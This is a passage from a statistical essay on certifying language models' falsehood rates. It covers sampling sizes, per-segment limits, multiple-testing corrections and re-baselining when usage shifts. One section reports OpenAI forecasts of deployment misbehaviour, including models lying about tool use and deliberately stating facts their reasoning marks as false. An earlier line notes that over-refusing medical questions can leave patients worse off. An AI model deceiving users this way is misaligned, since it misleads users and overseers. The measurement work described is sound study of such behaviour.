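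Someone still has to choose the 2%, and developers will still lobby over it, but the choice is easier to debate in public. A panel of doctors and patients can discuss how many wrong answers per 1,000 questions about doses are tolerable. It would have much more trouble agreeing on how many wrong film dates are as bad as one wrong dose.

Limits work best when they are set by subject and apply across all surfaces. A limit on medical questions would cover both a clinic in the enterprise segment and a person who asks about a dose in the chat app, whom a limit on the enterprise segment would miss. The certifier could also borrow the translators' rule for critical errors and set a much lower limit on severe falsehoods, such as 1 in 1,000 medical answers.

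Each limit needs its own sample. If a model's true error rate in a subject is 1%, an assessor needs about 1,000 graded answers to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 2%. To show with 95% confidence that severe falsehoods affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, the assessor would have to grade about 3,000 answers and find none. Adding limits also makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. A model with a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten independent limits has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Three or four subjects are probably enough for a general chat product, and medicine, law and personal finance are the obvious candidates.

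If the certificate states only pass or fail, the developer has no reason to improve the model once it is under the limit. The certificate should therefore also state the measured rate for each subject and, as with languages, how often the model declines to answer. The NOHARM results for the model that only offered reassurance suggest that refusing most medical questions could leave patients worse off.

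Weighting by stakes is still reasonable for a single product whose errors all do the same kind of damage. A bank could weight its help desk's answers by the amount of money involved, much as auditors and Medicare do, and its managers would understand the resulting figure. For a model that answers questions about films, doses and mortgages, the unweighted rate with a few separate limits is more useful to buyers.

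## One pooled certificate or separate ones

A certifier who sets a limit on the falsehood rate also has to decide which rates must meet it. Under a pooled rule, the model passes if its overall rate is under the limit. Under an all-pass rule, the model gets one certificate only if every segment's rate is under the limit. Under a per-segment rule, each segment passes or fails on its own. With a 4% limit, the three rules give different results for the four-segment example.

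| Rule | Result at a 4% limit | Share of answers certified |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Passes, at 3.75% | 100% |
| All-pass | Fails, because of chat in other languages (5%) and the API (8%) | 0% |
| Per-segment | English chat (2%) and enterprise operators (1%) pass, and the other two fail | 60% |

The two segments over the limit produce 69% of the false answers, and the pooled certificate covers both. The pooled rule also lets a small segment get much worse. If the enterprise operators' rate rose from 1% to 6%, the overall rate would only just reach 4%.

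If every segment is under 4%, any weighted average of them is too, so an all-pass certificate stays true whatever the usage mix. But under this rule, English chat gets no certificate because of errors in the API, and the developer has a reason to drop the API from the population. Users learn the most from the per-segment rule if they know which segment they are in, but it usually takes the most grading.

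### How many answers a limit takes

The table uses the true rates, but a certifier only has a sample. The formula from Poore and colleagues requires 299 random answers with no falsehoods to claim a falsehood rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Each separate certificate needs that many answers, however small its segment, so covering three surfaces in 20 languages (60 segments) takes 17,940. At ten minutes per answer, grading takes 2,990 hours for separate certificates and 50 for a pooled one.

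A test that allows no falsehoods also rejects many good segments. A segment with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. The certifier can instead grade more answers and allow a few falsehoods. Factories do this when they inspect goods. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes published tables that set the sample size and the number of failures allowed.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of when language models should decline medical questions, uses an exact version of this test in each group of questions. The test computes

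p = Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ E]

which is the chance of finding E or fewer errors in n answers if the true rate were exactly the limit α. If p is 5% or less, the segment passes. For a limit of 1%, this gives:

| Falsehoods allowed | Answers needed | Chance that a segment with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

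The certifier has to choose a row before grading starts. Suppose a certifier plans for 299 answers, finds one falsehood, and then grades another 174 to try to meet the second row. This gives a segment with a true falsehood rate of exactly 1% a second chance to pass, and raises its probability of getting a certificate from 5% to 7.6%.

The distance between the true rate and the limit affects how many answers the certifier must grade even more than the number of segments does. With a 4% limit, English chat, which has a true rate of 2%, has about an 80% chance of passing if the certifier grades 500 answers and allows 12 falsehoods. The pooled rate of 3.75% is so close to the limit that the certifier would have to grade about 37,000 answers to give the same chance of passing. In this example, a pooled certificate would require far more graded answers than certificates for the two good segments.

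These calculations assume that the graders make no mistakes. If an automated grader wrongly marks 1% of true answers as false, a model that never errs has only a 5% chance of having all 299 answers marked true. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a test for this situation. A language model grades a large sample, a smaller set with known grades is used to estimate its error rate, and the pass mark allows for both the errors and the uncertainty in that estimate. A certifier could also have people check every answer that the grader marks as false. This would correct the false alarms but would not catch the falsehoods the grader misses. If the grader misses a tenth of all falsehoods, the certifier needs 332 answers with no falsehood found, instead of 299.

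### When many tests need a correction

Statisticians often make each test stricter when they run many at once, because more tests give more chances of a false success. Whether a certifier needs to do this depends on the claim the tests support.

An all-pass certificate doesn't need stricter tests. If the certificate is false, at least one segment is over the limit. That segment has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, and the certificate requires every segment to pass. The chance of a false certificate is therefore at most 5%, whether there are two segments or 60.

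The statistician Berger, in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, studied the same problem for products that must meet several standards. Berger proposed testing each standard separately and accepting the product only if it passes every test, and showed that this keeps the buyer's risk at the chosen level. The American drug regulator, the FDA, takes the same view in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), which says that a trial that must succeed on every main outcome needs no correction for multiple testing, because it can succeed in only one way.

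As with the limits for high-stakes subjects, the drawback is that good products fail more often. In the FDA's example, a trial has an 80% chance of showing each of two real and independent effects, so it has only a 64% chance of showing both. If there are 60 segments and one answer in 1,000 is false in each, a tenth of what the limit allows, each segment has a 74% chance of giving 299 answers with no falsehoods. The chance that all 60 do so is about one in 62 million.

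Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, correct instead for the risk of rejecting a harmless change. Some experiments at Spotify have several "guardrail" measures, none of which may get much worse. Schultzberg and colleagues keep the significance level of those tests unchanged and enlarge the experiment, so that a harmless change is likely to pass them all. A certifier could do the same by grading 913 answers per segment and allowing four falsehoods in each. The model with one false answer in 1,000 would then have about an 86% chance of passing all 60 tests, which would require grading 54,780 answers in total.

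Loosening each test would be cheaper. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) cites work that favours this because all-pass tests often miss real effects. The argument has some merit, since an all-pass rule can be stricter than its individual tests. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out that if two independent tests at the 5% level should both fail, the chance that both pass by accident is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But the FDA rejects looser tests for trials, and a certifier should too. If 59 segments are nearly perfect and one is over the limit, only that segment's own test protects its users. Loosening every test to 16% could give those users a 16% chance of a false certificate.

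Separate certificates are different because each one is a new chance to be wrong. If all 60 segments were exactly at the limit, tests at the 5% level would certify about three of them, and the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 95%. To keep that chance under 5%, the certifier can divide the 5% by 60, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Each segment then needs

n ≥ ln(0.05 ÷ 60) ÷ ln 0.99 = 705.5

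or 706 answers without a falsehood, and 42,360 in all. Good segments suffer here too. One with a true rate of 0.1% has a 49% chance of passing, compared with 74% before the correction.

Not everyone thinks separate certificates need a correction for multiple testing. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that when a researcher draws one conclusion from one test, running other tests doesn't make that conclusion less reliable. Someone who uses only Portuguese chat and reads only its certificate has the same protection whether the certifier tested one segment or 60.

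That is right for a user who chose the segment first, but it doesn't protect someone who sees only the segments that passed, for example in an advertisement. Suppose 50 of the 60 segments have a true rate at the limit and the other ten have a true rate of 0.5%. Without a correction, about 2.5 of the 50 and 2.2 of the ten would pass, so more than half of the certificates would go to segments that shouldn't have them. If the developer will advertise the certificates as a group, the certifier should correct for the number of tests. Either way, the certifier should publish every segment's result, including the failures.

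A mixed rule avoids much of the extra grading. The certifier could issue a single certificate if the overall rate is under 4% and no segment is over 10%. The model in the four-segment example would pass, since its worst segment is at 8%, and the tests would need no correction to guard against false certification. The looser segment limit also takes fewer graded answers to check. The certificate would still have to list the four rates, because a programmer might not accept 8%.

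### Uneven weights and oversampling

A sample can be worth much less than its size suggests if some answers count more than others. Survey statisticians estimate its effective size, meaning the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision, as

(Σw)² ÷ Σw²

where w is each answer's weight. Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 answers at random and gives 50 of them, those from enterprise operators, a stakes weight of 20. The weights add up to 1,950 and their squares to 20,950, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 182. The assessor would need about 5,500 to get back the precision of 1,000 equal ones.

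The formula assumes that heavily weighted answers are about as likely to be false as the others. In the stakes example, the 1,000 answers are worth about 376 for Model A, which gets 1% of enterprise answers wrong, and about 146 for Model B, which gets 6% wrong. The assessor doesn't know these rates beforehand, so 182 is a reasonable figure for planning.

Sampling in proportion to stakes, with 513 of the 1,000 answers from enterprise operators, avoids the loss. But the sample then estimates the ordinary volume-weighted rate only as precisely as about 538 answers sampled in proportion to traffic, because 487 answers have to represent 95% of traffic. A certifier who wants both rates from one sample has to accept less precision in at least one of them.

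An assessor who oversamples a group relative to its share of traffic has to weight the results back to that share, as YouTube does. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) shows how large the correction can be. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism. Metzger ranked the 46,479 translations by their apparent risk of error, took all of the top 500 and drew 500 from each of five lower-risk groups. Three other language models then judged each sampled translation, and the majority decided.

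| Risk group | Translations in the group | Graded | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 49.6% |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 16.8% |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 12.4% |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 10.6% |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 9.4% |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 10.0% |

Of the 3,000 graded translations, 18.1% had an error. But the top 500 are a sixth of the sample and only about 1% of all the translations. Multiplying each group's error rate by its size and adding the results gives an estimated 5,667 translations with errors, or 12.2% of the total, so the 18.1% figure overstates the error rate by nearly half.

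Oversampling helped Metzger find serious mistakes. The sample contained 207 major errors, 140 of them in the top 500, while a uniform sample of the same size would have contained about 88. But oversampling did not make the overall estimate more precise, because most errors were outside the top 500. The 95% confidence interval ran from 11.0% to 13.4%, about the same as for a uniform sample of 3,000. YouTube gains more from oversampling risky videos because the violations it looks for are much rarer and more concentrated.

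A certifier would use oversampling mainly to get enough answers from small segments. If Yoruba makes up 0.1% of traffic, the certifier can grade 500 Yoruba answers, publish their falsehood rate, and still give them a weight of 0.1% in the overall rate.

### Borrowing strength from other segments

An assessor who has only 100 answers in a segment can also use results from similar segments. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. The usual method pulls a noisy estimate toward the average of its group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the formula

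estimate = μ + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (Z − μ)

where Z is the segment's own measured rate, μ is the group's average, τ² is how much true rates vary between segments, and σ² is the sampling variance of Z. A segment with a large sample has a small σ² and keeps nearly its own rate, while a small sample moves most of the way to the average. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that, under a model like this one, the adjusted estimates have a lower squared error on average than the raw ones.

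Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (*Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, 2026) apply the idea to language models with HIP-LLM, a method built on operational profiles. It arranges a model's tasks in three levels: subdomains, such as two kinds of Python problem; domains, such as coding; and the whole model. Results in one subdomain change the estimates for others in the same domain but not for other domains, on the reasoning that skill at coding is weak evidence of skill at law. The method then combines the estimates across levels using each subdomain's and domain's share of use.

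Within a domain, the other subdomains act like extra test results. If the assessor holds the domain's average and the strength of the link fixed, the estimate in terms of falsehoods is

(falsehoods found + ν × domain average) ÷ (answers graded + ν)

where ν is the number of extra answers that the neighbours are worth. Choosing ν requires judgment, so HIP-LLM accepts a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one. It repeats the calculation across the range and reports the lowest and highest results. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate "moderate confidence" in prior beliefs about a domain into a ν between 30 and 100.

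That range is wide enough to change a certifier's decision. Suppose graders find 12 falsehoods in 100 Yoruba answers, the other languages average 4%, and the limit for small languages is 10%. The raw rate of 12% is over the limit, and so is the estimate of 10.2% with a ν of 30, but a ν of 100 lowers the estimate to 8%. If Yoruba really is worse than the other languages, their good results have hidden the problem in that last estimate. With 120 falsehoods in 1,000 answers, the estimate would be between 11.3% and 11.8%, so the other languages would barely change it.

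The lower average error doesn't rule this out, because the method gains accuracy on typical segments but loses some on unusual ones, which a certifier most needs to find. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of models across languages, found that every model it tested scored higher in languages with more resources. Pulling all languages toward one average would therefore tend to overstate the scores of languages with few resources. An assessor can reduce this bias by borrowing only from languages with similar resources, although the results of Islam and colleagues suggest that this grouping may not work for falsehoods.

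The evidence that HIP-LLM improves accuracy is weak. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a model with a known success rate of 58.6% and between 100 and 1,000 test results in each of four subdomains. Given the correct usage shares, HIP-LLM's error was between 0.44 and 1.22 percentage points, depending on the prior, compared with 0.78 points for a simple method that did not share information between subdomains. With ten times as much data, two of HIP-LLM's reported ranges for the median fall outside its 90% intervals, which is impossible, so some published figures must be wrong. The simulation also measured only the overall success rate and did not test whether the method would detect poor performance in one subdomain.

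The tests on real models have a similar problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran four models on two coding tests and two reading tests, and weighted the tests by size because they had no usage data. GPT-4o got 90.9% of the questions right on one reading test and 55.2% on the other. Combining its four scores with the stated weights gives a success rate of about 68%, the lowest of the four models. Yet in the reported results, GPT-4o ranks second and every model has a success rate between about 80% and 87%. With so many test results, prior beliefs could hardly explain the difference.

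GPT-4o's two reading scores show how a pooled rate can mislead. GPT-4o succeeds on 87% of reading tasks if the harder test makes up 10% of them, but on only 59% if the harder test makes up 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same tests, so its pooled rate stays between 85% and 89% across the same range of mixes.

HIP-LLM also predicts how likely a model is to complete a series of tasks without an error. In the four-segment example, the overall falsehood rate of 3.75% gives a 68% chance that ten answers in a row contain no falsehoods. That calculation draws each answer from the whole usage mix, but most people stay in one segment. The chance for ten answers is 82% in English chat and 43% through the API.

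Results borrowed from other segments can help a certifier decide where to grade more answers, and can provide a best guess to publish beside a small segment's own figures. A certifier should not use them to pass a segment that would fail on its own answers.

### Segments too small to certify

With a small sample, a certifier often can't tell whether a segment meets the limit. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a study of fairness across small groups of people, uses the term "resolution limit" for the point where the uncertainty exceeds the difference being measured. Its fairness score counts only the part of a group's disadvantage that chance can't explain, so a group with too little data scores zero. This is sensible for avoiding false alarms when training a model, but a zero may only mean that nobody has collected enough data. A certificate needs to distinguish a segment that passed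 from one the certifier couldn't judge.

Suppose the limit is 4% and the certifier has 100 graded answers from a segment. At the 5% level, the results mean:

| Falsehoods in 100 answers | Status |
|---|---|
| 0 | Certified |
| 1 to 7 | Not certified, because the evidence is insufficient |
| 8 or more | Failed |

Even a segment with a true rate of 1% has only a 37% chance of producing no falsehoods in 100 answers, so most good segments of this size would end up in the middle row. The certifier should first try to collect more answers, by drawing all that are available or by sampling over a longer period.

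If that isn't enough, the certifier can merge the segment with others that share a likely cause of error, such as the same surface and search tool. It has to choose the groups before grading, or a developer could ask for whichever grouping passes. Merging can also hide a segment that fails on its own. If one language has 8 false answers in 100 and the rest of its group has 9 in 900, the merged rate is 1.7%, well under the limit, even though that language fails. The certifier should therefore check each segment's results and remove any that fails.

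A segment that is still too small to test should appear on the certificate as "not certified", with the number of answers graded, the number found false and the segment's share of use. If 3 of 100 answers were false, the certifier could add that the true rate may be as high as 7.6%, the upper 95% limit. The certifier should draw the segment boundaries, because a developer might avoid a failure by splitting a bad segment into pieces too small to test. It should also let the developer advertise the model as certified only if the uncertified share of use is below a set limit, perhaps 5%.

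## Re-baselining when the usage mix shifts

A model's overall falsehood rate can change while the model stays the same, because people start using it for different things. Suppose that, in the four-segment example, new customers build products on the API in the year after certification and double the API's share of answers. The developer then releases a successor that makes a fifth fewer errors in every segment.

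| Segment | Old share | New share | Original model false | Successor false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English consumer chat | 55% | 40% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Consumer chat in other languages | 20% | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| API without search | 20% | 40% | 8% | 6.4% |
| Enterprise operators | 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Overall, with the old shares | | | 3.75% | 3.00% |
| Overall, with the new shares | | | 4.80% | 3.84% |

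The original model's rate rises from 3.75% to 4.80%, although it answers each kind of request as well as before. With a 4% limit, it would lose its certificate. The successor scores 3.84% with the new shares, and anyone who compares that with the 3.75% on the old certificate will conclude that the developer made the model slightly worse.

Re-baselining prevents this mistake. The certifier replaces the old usage mix with a newer one and links the old and new figures, so readers can tell a change in the model from a change in its use.

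### Splitting the change in two

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two overall rates into a mix effect and a rate effect. If w and p are a segment's old share and falsehood rate, and w′ and p′ are the new ones, then

mix effect = Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) × (pᵢ + p′ᵢ) ÷ 2

rate effect = Σ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ) × (wᵢ + w′ᵢ) ÷ 2

The two effects always add up to the total change. For the move from the original model to its successor, they are, in percentage points:

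| Segment | Mix effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|
| English consumer chat | −0.270 | −0.190 |
| Consumer chat in other languages | −0.225 | −0.175 |
| API without search | +1.440 | −0.480 |
| Enterprise operators | 0 | −0.010 |
| Total | +0.945 | −0.855 |

The successor's improvement lowered the rate by 0.855 points, but the shift toward the API raised it by 0.945, so readers see a rise of 0.09 points.

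Kitagawa's method uses averages because the size of each effect depends on what one holds fixed. The shift in use adds 1.05 points at the original model's error rates but only 0.84 at the successor's lower rates. There is no reason to prefer either figure, so the method takes their midpoint.

The mix effect only captures shifts between the segments the certifier defined. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the API's answers come from a coding tool with a 3% falsehood rate and half from other customers with a 13% rate. If the other customers grow to 70% of API traffic, the API's overall rate rises from 8% to 10%. With four segments, the calculation would count this rise as a decline in the model's performance.

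### How fast usage has shifted

Several large usage studies cover more than one period. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks consumer use of ChatGPT, and more of its figures appear in Harvard Gazette (2025) and the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Anthropic compared two samples of Claude.ai conversations taken three months apart. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) covers six months of Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

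| Product | Kind of use | Start | End | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Not for work | 53% | over 70% | June 2024 to June 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Seeking information | 14% | 24% | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Writing | 36% | 24% | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| Claude.ai | Coursework | 19% | 12% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Claude.ai | Personal | 35% | 42% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
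| Bing Copilot | Simple factual lookups | 62.4% | 49.2% | April to September 2024 |
| Bing Copilot | Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | April to September 2024 |

Shifts of this size can noticeably change a falsehood rate. Suppose ChatGPT gave false answers to 4% of information-seeking messages and 1% of all others. The rise in information-seeking from 14% to 24% of messages would then raise the overall rate by about a fifth, from 1.42% to 1.72%, with no change to the model.

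Some of the movement is seasonal. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, and part of the rest to more casual users who began signing up around February. In a later edition, Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A certifier who compared a sample from April with one from May would find a large change in the usage mix, but one that reverses every year. Anthropic used a single week of data for each of its earlier editions but now samples conversations every day.

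New users seem to change the mix more than existing users do. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users and found that their habits barely changed. The shifts across all of Copilot were about three times as large, because later adopters used it differently from the start. The study excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024, so the mix across all users may have shifted less than the table suggests.

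OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up. That count is cumulative, so it doesn't show that their usual mix of tasks has changed. Someone who asks for one poem and then goes back to recipes has still tried a new task. The paper also reports that people who mainly write in a language other than English are now over half of ChatGPT's active users. If a developer's model is weaker in those languages, its overall failure rate could rise as the product spreads.

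A new feature can change the usage mix within weeks. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image generation. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a share of 7.8% after another image release in April 2026. A certifier can therefore use sign-ups, launches and price changes as early warnings that the mix may shift.

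Measuring drift also requires a stable way of classifying use. Anthropic reported that computing tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai use in August 2025 and 35% in February 2026, a relative fall of about 3%. Yet in the March 2026 report that gives the 35% figure, Anthropic also says the share fell by 18% over that period. Anthropic may have reclassified the older conversations, but a reader can't tell from the two reports which decline is correct.

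### OpenAI's simulated deployments

If the mix changes this quickly, past traffic may be a poor guide to how a new model will perform. OpenAI has tested this. Williams and colleagues took old ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. Automated graders then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment or lying about using a tool, appeared in the new answers. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecast from the old conversations.

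The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study covered only the Thinking models and left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, employees' conversations, temporary chats and anything with a file attached. A study with these exclusions would miss the API's growth in the four-segment example.

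Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and deployment, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get here because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two can still put them in roughly the right order.

A harder test compares the simulation with the assumption that the previous model's rates will continue. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat that assumption overall, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. It did better in categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for eight of the 11.

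The researchers had registered their forecasts in advance, but had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for "fabricated facts" as 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 267.7. Correcting the error changed the simulation's apparent small overall advantage in this comparison to a small disadvantage. Neither difference was statistically significant.

"Fabricated facts" is also the category closest to falsehood, and the simulation forecast it badly, predicting 127.2 cases per 100,000 answers when the actual rate was 322.3. But the category covers only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not, so honest mistakes don't count. The study therefore measured misbehavior, and how well past traffic predicts ordinary falsehoods remains untested.

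Williams and colleagues also separated two sources of error. They isolated the effect of changing use by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's time and from its own, then comparing the rates. They isolated flaws in the simulation by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated answers with its real ones. These flaws caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for forecasts of rare misbehavior, but a certifier working with a 4% limit would need much better accuracy.

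Misbehavior rates also varied from week to week under the same model. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change between successive models, but for the categories that varied most, the reverse was true. OpenAI adjusted the models' hidden instructions during this time, so changing use can't explain all of the variation. The researchers sampled from long periods to get broad coverage and even out seasonal changes, but concluded that sampling only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

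An outsider without access to recent traffic will make larger errors. When the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat contains unusually many heavy users and a lot of automated traffic, so it would be a poor source for a certificate's usage mix.

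In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much that the forecasts and the actual rates were no longer comparable. Instead, it ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the new simulation on the same old conversations and compared the results. This gives a fair comparison of the two models but leaves no way to find out whether the GPT-5.5 forecasts were right. To avoid this, a certifier that changes its method should run the old and new versions of the method side by side at least once.

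### Standard mixes, chain-linking and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to publish two rates. One uses the current mix and gives the share of answers that are false now. The other uses a standard mix, fixed for several years so that readers can compare models. If the old shares are the standard mix, the successor's certificate would list 3.84% for current use and 3.00% for comparison with the original model's 3.75%.

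A pass-or-fail limit should apply to the current rate, even if the developer of the original model would lose its certificate because of its customers' choices. The developer could fairly object, but people would still be getting more false answers than the limit allows. The developer can also act to lower the rate, for example by giving API customers the search tool that its chat app uses.

A standard mix slowly becomes unrealistic, and the certifier eventually has to replace it. The certifier can connect comparisons made before and after the change by chain-linking, as statisticians do when they update the basket of goods behind a price index. This requires measuring one model on both mixes. For example, if the original model's index is 100 and its successor's rate on the old mix is 80% of the original's, the successor's index is 80. The certifier then measures the successor on the new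 mix, where its rate is 3.84%. If a third model's rate on that mix is 3.46%, a tenth lower, its index is 72.

Linking too often can produce nonsense. Suppose a model has two segments of equal size, with falsehood rates of 2% and 8%. An update changes both rates to 4%, and the first segment grows to 80% of use. The developer then reverses the update, and use returns to an even split. Everything is back where it began, but the index is not:

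| Step | Mix used for the link | Change in the rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 |
| The update | 50% and 50% | 5% to 4% | 80 |
| The reversal | 80% and 20% | 4% to 3.2% | 64 |

The index shows a 36% improvement that did not occur. Seasonal swings in use could have the same effect if the certifier linked every quarter, so it should link at most once a year, always in the same season. It should also check the index occasionally by comparing two models from far apart in the series on a single usage mix.

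A certifier that already has graded answers from the old mix can reweight them instead of grading a new sample. Each answer's weight is its segment's new share of usage divided by its old share. In a sample of 5,000 from the old mix, each of the 1,000 API answers would count twice, and each English chat answer would count about 0.73 times. The reweighted estimate is 4.80%, the correct figure for the new mix. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a fresh sample of the same size, because the estimate depends heavily on the 1,000 API answers.

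Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, published in August, propose a version that needs fewer human grades. An automated grader scores every answer, people grade a random subset, and the estimate is

Y − β × (S₁ − S₂)

where Y is the falsehood rate in the subset according to people, S₁ is the average automated score in the subset, and S₂ is the average score across all the answers. All three use the new shares as weights. The coefficient β reflects how closely the automated scores track the human grades. For example, suppose people find that 5% of the subset is false. The automated grader flags 7% of the subset but only 6% of all the answers, so the subset probably contains slightly more falsehoods than it should. With a β of 0.6, the estimate falls to 4.4%.

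The automated grader doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If its scores are useless, β approaches zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human grades. Zhang and colleagues tested a related estimator, which measures accuracy at different levels of difficulty or length, on eight sets of questions. On average, it was about 5.5 times as efficient as using the human grades alone. They derived the version for a new usage mix mathematically but did not test it on data.

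### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the certifier knows the new shares, that the old sample contains every kind of current use, and that the model's accuracy within each segment hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumptions in their proof. Real use can violate all of them.

Reweighting can't show how often a model is wrong in a kind of use that has no graded answers. Suppose the developer launches an agent that comes to produce 10% of all answers, while the other uses keep the new shares among themselves. For the original model, the other 90% of answers have a falsehood rate of 4.80%. Without evidence about the agent, the overall rate could be between 4.3% and 14.3%. Anthropic changed its research methods in 2026 because long agent tasks had grown so much that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude. A certifier who had kept reweighting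 old chats would have missed that growth.

Changes within a segment are harder to notice, because the old sample still seems to cover it. If the API's rate has risen from 8% to 10% because its customers have changed, reweighting the old sample gives 4.80% when the true rate is 5.60%. Facts also go out of date. A model without search may name a country's prime minister correctly when the certifier grades its answer, but the same answer may be wrong a month later.

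A small fresh sample from each segment can reveal large changes of this kind but not moderate ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 16%, the certifier needs about 260 graded answers from before the change and 260 from after it. For a rise from 8% to 10%, it needs about 3,200 from each period. Reweighting is therefore best used as a stopgap. When the mix shifts, the certifier can publish a provisional rate within days and replace it with one from a fresh sample within a few months.

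### The year 2000 standard for American death rates

American health statisticians have used a standard mix since the 1940s. Old people are much more likely to die than young ones, so an ageing country's death rate can rise even while the risk falls at every age. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) therefore multiplies the death rate in each age group (the segment) by that group's share of a fixed "standard population" (the standard mix) and adds up the results.

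For decades, NCHS used the 1940 U.S. population. People aged 65 and over made up 6.8% of that population but nearly 13% of Americans by the late 1990s. Other federal agencies used the 1970 population, so two agencies could correctly calculate and publish different cancer death rates for the same year. In 1998, the Department of Health and Human Services told all its agencies to use the projected 2000 population, starting with deaths in 1999.

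The new weights raised the age-adjusted death rate for 1995 from about 500 per 100,000 people to more than 900, although the number of deaths was the same. Some comparisons changed too. The 1995 death rate for Black Americans was about 1.6 times the rate for white Americans with the 1940 standard and about 1.4 times with the 2000 standard. The relative gap was widest among younger adults, who have less weight in the 2000 standard. Between 1980 and 1995, the cancer death rate fell slightly with the old weights and rose slightly with the new ones.

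A new standard mix for language models could likewise reverse a ranking. If one model is more accurate in English chat and another is more accurate through the API, the certifier's choice of mix may determine which one looks more accurate overall. Certifiers should therefore all use the same new mix, and they should choose it before calculating any model's rate with it.

NCHS kept its series usable by recalculating earlier years with the new weights. It could do this because it had kept the number of deaths and people in each age group, not just the overall rates. Others can recalculate a certifier's total for any usage mix only if the certifier publishes every segment's rate along with the overall 3.75%.

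In 1999 the United States also adopted a new international classification of causes of death, which is more like a change in the grading rule. To measure its effect, NCHS classified deaths from 1996 under both the old and new rules. It attributed about 30% fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia under the new rules. Without this comparison, readers could have mistaken the reclassification for a real fall in deaths from these diseases. A certifier that revises its definition of a falsehood should likewise regrade a sample of old answers under the new definition.

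### Electric driving in plug-in hybrids

The EU revised the weights for plug-in hybrids because its assumption about how much people drive these cars on electricity had been wrong from the start. The American standard, by contrast, was once realistic but became outdated as the population aged.

The official figure is essentially a weighted average of two segments:

official emissions = u × emissions using the battery + (1 − u) × emissions using the engine

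The weight u is the assumed share of electric driving. The EU calculates it from how far the car can go on one charge, using a curve that rises with range. In 2023 it adopted rules that lower the curve in two steps. For a car that can drive about 70 kilometres on a charge, and that emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on its engine, the results are:

| Rules for newly approved models | Assumed electric share | Official emissions |
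|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 84% | 24 g/km |
| From 2025 | 54% | 69 g/km |
| From 2027 | 34% | 99 g/km |

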